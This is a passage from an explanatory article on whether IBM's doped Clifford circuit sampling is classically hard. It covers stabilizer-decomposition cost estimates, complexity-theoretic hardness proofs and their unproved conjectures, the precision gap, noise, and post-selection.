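Stabilizer decompositions may be more useful against the follow-up circuit that the experimenters posted in November, which has 35 T gates in its first 35 layers. As a next step, Qiu and colleagues suggest decomposing only the early T gates. This would mean writing the state after layer 35 as a sum of stabilizer states, running the existing method on the remaining layers for each term, and adding up the amplitudes.

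The exponents above give a rough estimate of the work. An exact decomposition of 35 T gates needs about 2^(0.396 × 35), or 15,000, terms. The successor's certified fidelity is only 0.162, and based on the extent, an approximation of that quality needs about 300 terms. If each term took 4.9 seconds, as a pass does for the revised circuit, a single GPU would need about 20 hours to produce one exact sample and about 25 minutes to produce one at a fidelity of 0.162.

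These times assume that the rest of the successor is as easy to simulate as the revised circuit. Additional T gates in its middle layers would either multiply the number of terms or enlarge the table for each term, and the estimate is sensitive to both. Every ten T gates added to the exact expansion multiply the number of terms by about 16. Nobody has published such a simulation.

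## What complexity theory proves about the task

Running-time estimates cover only known algorithms. Complexity theory can rule out every fast classical algorithm, but its results describe how the work grows as circuits get larger, and they depend on unproved assumptions. Martiel and colleagues give such results for a family of circuits closely related to the ones they ran. The results are still valid, although classical computers have since simulated both the first circuit and the revised one.

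### Counting problems and the polynomial hierarchy

A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, asking whether some combination of true and false values satisfies the logical formula "a AND (b OR c)" is an NP problem, because a proposed combination is easy to check. Asking how many combinations satisfy it is a counting problem, and #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of such counting problems. Here the answer is 3 out of 8, but no known method is fast for every formula with hundreds of variables. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

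The polynomial hierarchy starts with NP and adds alternations of "there is" and "for all". A typical second-level question is whether there is a setting of some variables that makes a formula true for all values of the others. The third level adds another "there is". Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that every level contains problems that the level below does not. If two neighbouring levels were the same, all higher levels would equal them too, and the hierarchy would collapse. This would happen if P equalled NP, so the assumption that the hierarchy doesn't collapse is stronger than the assumption that P and NP differ.

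Toda's theorem shows that a computer that can count solutions can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. So if counting were already possible at some level, the hierarchy would collapse to about that level.

### Any quantum computation from one repeated pattern

Each round of the circuits in the proof applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit, then CZ gates to pairs of neighbouring qubits, then a rotation e^(iαZ) to every qubit, with a separate angle α for each. The CZ gates act on the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and so on in one round, and on the pairs 2–3, 4–5 and so on in the next. Apart from an overall phase, a T gate is the rotation with α = −π/8. The experimental circuits also fit this pattern, because a √X gate is equivalent to a Hadamard gate between two Clifford rotations about Z.

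Martiel and colleagues prove that this family is universal: with freely chosen angles and polynomial depth, it can perform any quantum computation. They first set every angle to 0. Let G stand for two rounds without rotations, one with each pattern of CZ gates. On an open chain of four qubits, repeating G changes an X on qubit 3 as follows:

X₃ → Z₂X₃ → X₁X₃ → X₁Z₂X₃ → X₃.

In the first step, the Hadamard gates turn the X into a Z and back into an X, and the CZ gate between qubits 2 and 3 then adds a Z on qubit 2. Later steps add operators that cancel earlier ones. After four repetitions, every Pauli operator on the four qubits returns to itself, so the whole sequence does nothing. On a chain of n qubits, the number of repetitions needed grows in proportion to n.

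Turning on a single rotation now produces a new gate. A rotation directly after the first layer of Hadamard gates has the same effect as the rotation e^(iαX) before that layer, because a Hadamard gate swaps X and Z. The remaining gates together do nothing, so the full cycle performs only that X rotation. A rotation at the end of the cycle gives a Z rotation, and one directly after the second layer of Hadamard gates gives e^(iαZX) on two neighbouring qubits, which entangles them. X and Z rotations together can make any one-qubit gate, and adding an entangling gate between neighbours makes any circuit possible.

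The argument also works on a ring, where the operators wrap around instead of dropping off the end. If n is a power of two, 3n repetitions of G restore the starting point. For 64 qubits, performing a single gate this way would take 192 repetitions, or 384 layers of CZ gates, but the revised circuit has only 73 layers.

### Why some output probabilities are hard to compute

A universal family includes circuits built to count. Let f be a logical formula with m variables. One such circuit prepares an even mix of all 2ᵐ inputs, flips the sign of every input that satisfies f, and applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit again. The amplitude of the all-zero string is then

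(N₀ − N₁)/2ᵐ,

where N₁ inputs satisfy f and N₀ do not. For "a AND (b OR c)" it is (5 − 3)/8 = ¼, so the probability is 1/16. Anyone who can compute this probability learns the difference between N₀ and N₁ apart from its sign, and a version of the formula with one extra variable settles the sign. Computing output probabilities for every circuit in the family is therefore #P-hard. It remains so if the answer may be off by 2^(−poly(n)), where poly(n) stands for some fixed power of n, because different counts give probabilities that are at least that far apart.

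A sampler doesn't have to compute any probability, so the argument needs another step. A classical sampler is an ordinary program that uses random bits. If it uses ten, it has 1,024 possible runs, and a string that appears in 48 of them has a probability of 48/1,024. Each string's probability is therefore the number of runs that produce it divided by the known total. Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that one can estimate such counts to within a small percentage at the third level of the hierarchy.

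Quantum probabilities come from differences between counts, which are much harder to estimate than the counts themselves. If N₀ and N₁ are both close to 2⁹⁹, knowing each to within 1% reveals almost nothing about N₀ − N₁. For this reason, estimating a quantum probability can be #P-hard even when a large percentage error is allowed. An exact classical sampler for every circuit in the family would place these estimates in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, and by Toda's theorem the hierarchy would collapse to that level. *The magic cost of fermionic randomness* (2026) sets out this last step for a related sampling task.

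Martiel and colleagues reach the same conclusion using post-selection. In this proof, post-selection means keeping only the runs with a chosen outcome, even if that outcome occurs only once in 2ⁿ runs. A quantum computer with this ability could decide whether more than half of a formula's inputs satisfy it, which is enough to count the satisfying inputs. A classical computer with the same ability could solve only problems within the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. An exact classical sampler would make the two equally powerful and so collapse the hierarchy.

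This result concerns the worst case. It rules out a sampler that works for every choice of angles, but not one that fails only on a few specially constructed circuits. The experiment uses random circuits, so for the result to apply, typical circuits must be hard too.

### From the hardest circuits to typical ones

Martiel and colleagues follow a method that Bouland, Fefferman, Nirkhe and Vazirani introduced in 2019 for random circuit sampling. They connect a hard circuit to a random one by changing all the angles gradually. If α* is an angle in the hard circuit and β is a random angle, the corresponding angle in the intermediate circuit is

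α* + (1 − θ)β.

This circuit is the hard circuit at θ = 1, and at θ = 0 its angles are all uniformly random, whatever the hard circuit was. When θ is close to 0, the circuits are almost indistinguishable from random ones, so an algorithm that works on most random circuits also works on most of these.

Expanding each rotation as a power series and dropping the high powers gives a polynomial in θ that is close to the probability of a given output string. A polynomial is determined by its values at enough points, even if those points are close together. One can therefore run the algorithm on circuits near θ = 0, reconstruct the polynomial from its answers, and evaluate it at θ = 1 to obtain the probability for the hard circuit.

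Suppose the polynomial is a straight line, and the algorithm gives these seven answers:

| θ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.300 | 0.302 | 0.350 | 0.306 | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.312 |

Five of the answers lie on the line 0.3 + 0.2θ, and the other two, at θ = 0.02 and 0.05, are wrong. Any other line fits at most three answers, because it can cross the correct line only once and pass through at most the two wrong answers. We can therefore identify the correct line without knowing in advance which answers are wrong, and its value at θ = 1 is 0.5.

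For a polynomial of degree d, the proof uses 6d + 1 points and the Berlekamp–Welch algorithm, an error-correcting procedure that works if at least two thirds of the answers are correct. An algorithm that is right on 8/9 of all instances gives enough correct answers for at least two thirds of the random choices of β. Repeating the procedure with new random angles and taking the most common result therefore makes it reliable. This means that computing the probabilities on 8/9 of the instances is also #P-hard.

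The theorem covers exact values of the polynomial, which differ very slightly from the circuit's true probabilities. Martiel and colleagues note that the same techniques establish that computing the true probabilities to within an error of 2^(−poly(n)) is #P-hard.

The proof was not designed for circuits of a particular size. For a circuit of 64 qubits and 73 layers, with a rotation at each of its 4,672 places, the proof's error bounds require about 28,000 terms in each power series and a polynomial of degree about 260 million. The intermediate circuits must also stay very close to random. The proof's bound guarantees that their distribution is within 1% of the random one only when θ is at most about two millionths, and the polynomial has to be extrapolated from there to θ = 1.

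### The missing precision

Extending a polynomial that far magnifies small errors. If, in the example, the answers at 0 and 0.06 were each off by up to 0.001, the line through them could be off by about 0.032 at θ = 1, 32 times as much. For a parabola through three evenly spaced points in the same interval, the factor is about 2,100. This factor grows exponentially with the degree, so the proof works only if the errors in the algorithm's answers are extremely small.

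A realistic sampler makes much larger errors. If its output distribution has a total variation distance of 1% from the ideal one, its errors on all 2ⁿ strings add up to 2%, so the average error per string is 2% of the average probability, 2⁻ⁿ. Stockmeyer's method can use such a sampler to estimate most output probabilities to about that precision, as *Boson sampling beyond the dilute regime* (2026) describes for sampling experiments in general. Ruling out approximate samplers in this way would require showing that estimating the probabilities of typical circuits is #P-hard even when the permitted error is 2⁻ⁿ/poly(n).

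| Permitted error in an output probability | What is known for typical circuits in the family |
|---|---|
| 2^(−poly(n)) | #P-hard (proved) |
| 2⁻ⁿ/poly(n) | conjectured to be #P-hard; needed to rule out approximate samplers |
| 1/poly(n) | too coarse to encode a count |

The last row shows why precision matters. *Limits of quantum generative models with classical sampling hardness* (2025) points out that a classical computer can efficiently estimate the output probabilities of a family of circuits called IQP circuits to within 1/poly(n). Such an estimate doesn't help with the underlying counting problem, because the probabilities are so small that answering "zero" for a typical 64-bit string would be correct to within about 10⁻¹⁹.

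An error of 2⁻ⁿ/poly(n) is small compared with a typical probability only if the output is well spread over the strings, a property called anticoncentration. Let z be a string's probability divided by the average. If z² averages 2, as in the Porter–Thomas distribution, a standard inequality guarantees that at least one string in eight has at least half the average probability. Martiel and colleagues support anticoncentration with simulations. In a circuit with 24 qubits and 24 layers, adding T gates brought the output statistics closer to those of fully random states.

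If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse and estimating output probabilities to within 2⁻ⁿ/poly(n) is #P-hard, then no efficient classical algorithm can sample from typical circuits in the family to within a total variation distance of 1/poly(n). Both conditions are conjectures. Random circuit sampling has the same gap in its theory, so IBM is right that the new task meets the same criteria, but those criteria include an unproved conjecture.

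### Recent work on the conjecture

The result closest to the conjecture concerns BosonSampling, in which photons pass through a network of beam splitters and the output probabilities depend on a matrix function called the permanent. In *Exponential improvements to the average-case hardness of BosonSampling*, Bouland, Datta and colleagues (2024) proved #P-hardness at a precision that differs from the required one by a factor of e^(O(n^δ)), for any positive δ. The conjecture allows only a factor that is a power of n. They also proved an analogous result for random circuit sampling. They state that average-case hardness of sampling remains open for every proposal for quantum advantage, though their techniques may offer a way to prove that sampling is hard without first proving the conjecture about probabilities.

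Theorists settled several related questions in the second half of 2026. In August, Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that Frederic Koehler and Pui Kuen Leung had proved the Permanent Anti-Concentration Conjecture, which Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov had proposed 16 years earlier. It provides the anticoncentration step for BosonSampling. *Proof of the hiding conjecture for Gaussian boson sampling* (2026), also from August, supplies another step for a variant that uses a different kind of light. "Hiding" means that one can plant a hard instance inside a random experiment without the sampler being able to identify it.

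Hiding is easy to prove for the doped Clifford family because flipping an output bit has the same effect as changing a few of the random angles, and the changed angles are still uniformly random. The unresolved issue for this family is precision, which neither result addresses.

*Logarithmic-Depth Fermion Sampling* (September 2026) proves average-case hardness for a task with another type of particle, but only for errors up to 2^(−O(n log² n)), which is still too small a tolerance. In October, *The magic cost of fermionic randomness* again assumed average-case hardness as a conjecture. No one has published a proof or refutation of the conjecture for random circuits or for doped Clifford sampling.

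The other assumption, that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, still stands after OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by two theorists, reported. The hypothesis held that satisfiability of formulas, a standard NP problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables to solve. Its disproof does not imply that the hierarchy collapses, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial. The disproof is a reason for caution in calculating how long a circuit of a given size must take to simulate, because such calculations require assumptions about exact growth rates, which are stronger than the assumption that the hierarchy doesn't collapse.

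### Random angles and fixed T gates

Even if both conjectures are true, the theorem applies to a different set of circuits from the one the experimenters used. In the theorem, every qubit rotates by a random angle after every CZ layer. In the revised circuit, 314 of the 4,672 places have a T gate, which always rotates by the same angle, and all the other rotations are Clifford gates.

The checks make this difference hard to remove. A spacetime check allows a T gate, or any other non-Clifford rotation about Z, only where the check can't detect a Z error. The next Hadamard gate turns Z into X, so if a check allows a rotation at one place, a rotation in the next layer will usually disturb it. A typical circuit from the theorem therefore allows almost no useful checks, and the experimenters could not have used their method to measure or improve its fidelity.

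Qiu and colleagues could simulate the revised circuit because most of its T gates come late. Their simulation does not contradict the theorem, because random angles at every place would have included many early non-Clifford gates. A theorem about the actual experiment would have to cover circuits with T gates only where the checks allow them, and nobody has proved one.

### Near-perfect sampling and a fidelity of 0.35

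The theorem applies only to classical samplers that are more accurate than the quantum processor. It concerns samplers whose total variation distance from the ideal distribution is 1/poly(n), which shrinks towards zero as circuits grow. If errors produce uniformly random strings, the processor's output, with a fidelity of 0.349, has a distance of about 0.24. Coin flips have a distance of about 0.37, because the Porter–Thomas distribution is not very far from uniform.

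On hardware with a fixed error rate, the distance from the ideal distribution grows with circuit size. Doubling both the qubits and the layers quadruples the number of gates, so a fidelity of 0.35 would fall to about 0.35⁴, or 0.015. To keep the fidelity constant, the error per gate after post-selection has to fall to a quarter of its previous value with each such doubling.

Theorists have begun to study how noise affects hardness. *Hardness and Complexity Transition of Noisy Random Circuit Sampling* (2026) shows that if the average-case conjecture holds for ideal output probabilities, noisy ones are also hard to compute when the noise is within a specified range.

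A constant error rate can make some quantum circuits easy to sample from classically, even when theorists have evidence that the ideal versions are hard. *Polynomial-Time Classical Simulation of Noisy Quantum Circuits with Naturally Fault-Tolerant Gates* (Nelson, Rajakumar and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient classical algorithm for noisy Clifford circuits with gates between neighbouring qubits and non-Clifford components only in the initial state or the final measurement. The algorithm does not cover doped Clifford sampling, which has T gates inside the circuit and discards runs that fail the checks.

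Post-selection complicates any comparison for large circuits. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with independent faults and r independent checks, the share of runs that pass is at least 1 in 2ʳ, because several faults can cancel in the check results. With 12 checks, that share can't fall below 1 in 4,096, apart from runs discarded for other reasons. If every fault made a run fail, the share would instead shrink exponentially with the number of gates. A longer circuit with the same number of checks would still produce samples, but their fidelity would keep falling. More checks could catch more faults, but would also lead to more discarded runs.

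### Exponential growth at a fixed size

An asymptotic theorem is of little use for judging how hard one particular circuit is to simulate, and the first circuit is the clearest example. Martiel and colleagues write in the second version of their paper that the "theoretical framework is unchanged" from the first. They prove universality for the open chain and then extend it to the ring, and their average-case argument doesn't depend on the layout. The theory therefore applied to the first circuit's layout as much as to the revised one, yet Manabe and colleagues needed only half a minute on eight GPUs to compute each amplitude of the first circuit.

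The sweep is consistent with the theorem, which rules out polynomial-time algorithms for large circuits, because the sweep's time and memory grow exponentially with the number of layers, d, as 2^(d/2). At 70 layers, that factor is about 34 billion. For a polynomial algorithm whose running time grew as d⁶, the factor would be larger, about 118 billion.

The experimenters' separate 70-qubit experiment without T gates inside the circuit had a similar fate. Theoretical hardness results exist for circuits of that type too, but the method that Qiu and colleagues used needs to store only 2^(n/2) amplitudes. An open chain with as many layers as qubits needs the same number for the sweep, so one set of figures describes both methods:

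| Qubits | Entries in the largest array | Memory at eight bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2³⁵ | 256 GiB |
| 80 | 2⁴⁰ | 8 TiB |
| 90 | 2⁴⁵ | 256 TiB |
| 100 | 2⁵⁰ | 8 PiB |

Qiu and colleagues expect circuits without internal T gates to become impractical to simulate on GPU clusters between 80 and 90 qubits. An experiment only slightly larger than IBM's could therefore have been impractical to simulate with this method, although the complexity theory is the same at 70 qubits as at 90.

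The theorem does not guarantee that classical running time grows exponentially. A polynomial-time sampler would imply that the hierarchy collapses, but one whose running time grows as 2^(√n) would not. That function grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential, and at n = 64 it is only 256. Nobody knows of such an algorithm for these circuits, but the theorem and its two conjectures do not rule one out.

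The fact that a known method needs exponential resources also doesn't prove that the task is hard. Qiu and colleagues constructed a family of circuits with T gates for which the width of their own method, and so its memory, grows without limit. A different method, which treats the qubits as particles that don't interact, simulates the same circuits easily. Likewise, the November successor's large width is an obstacle for their method but not necessarily for others.
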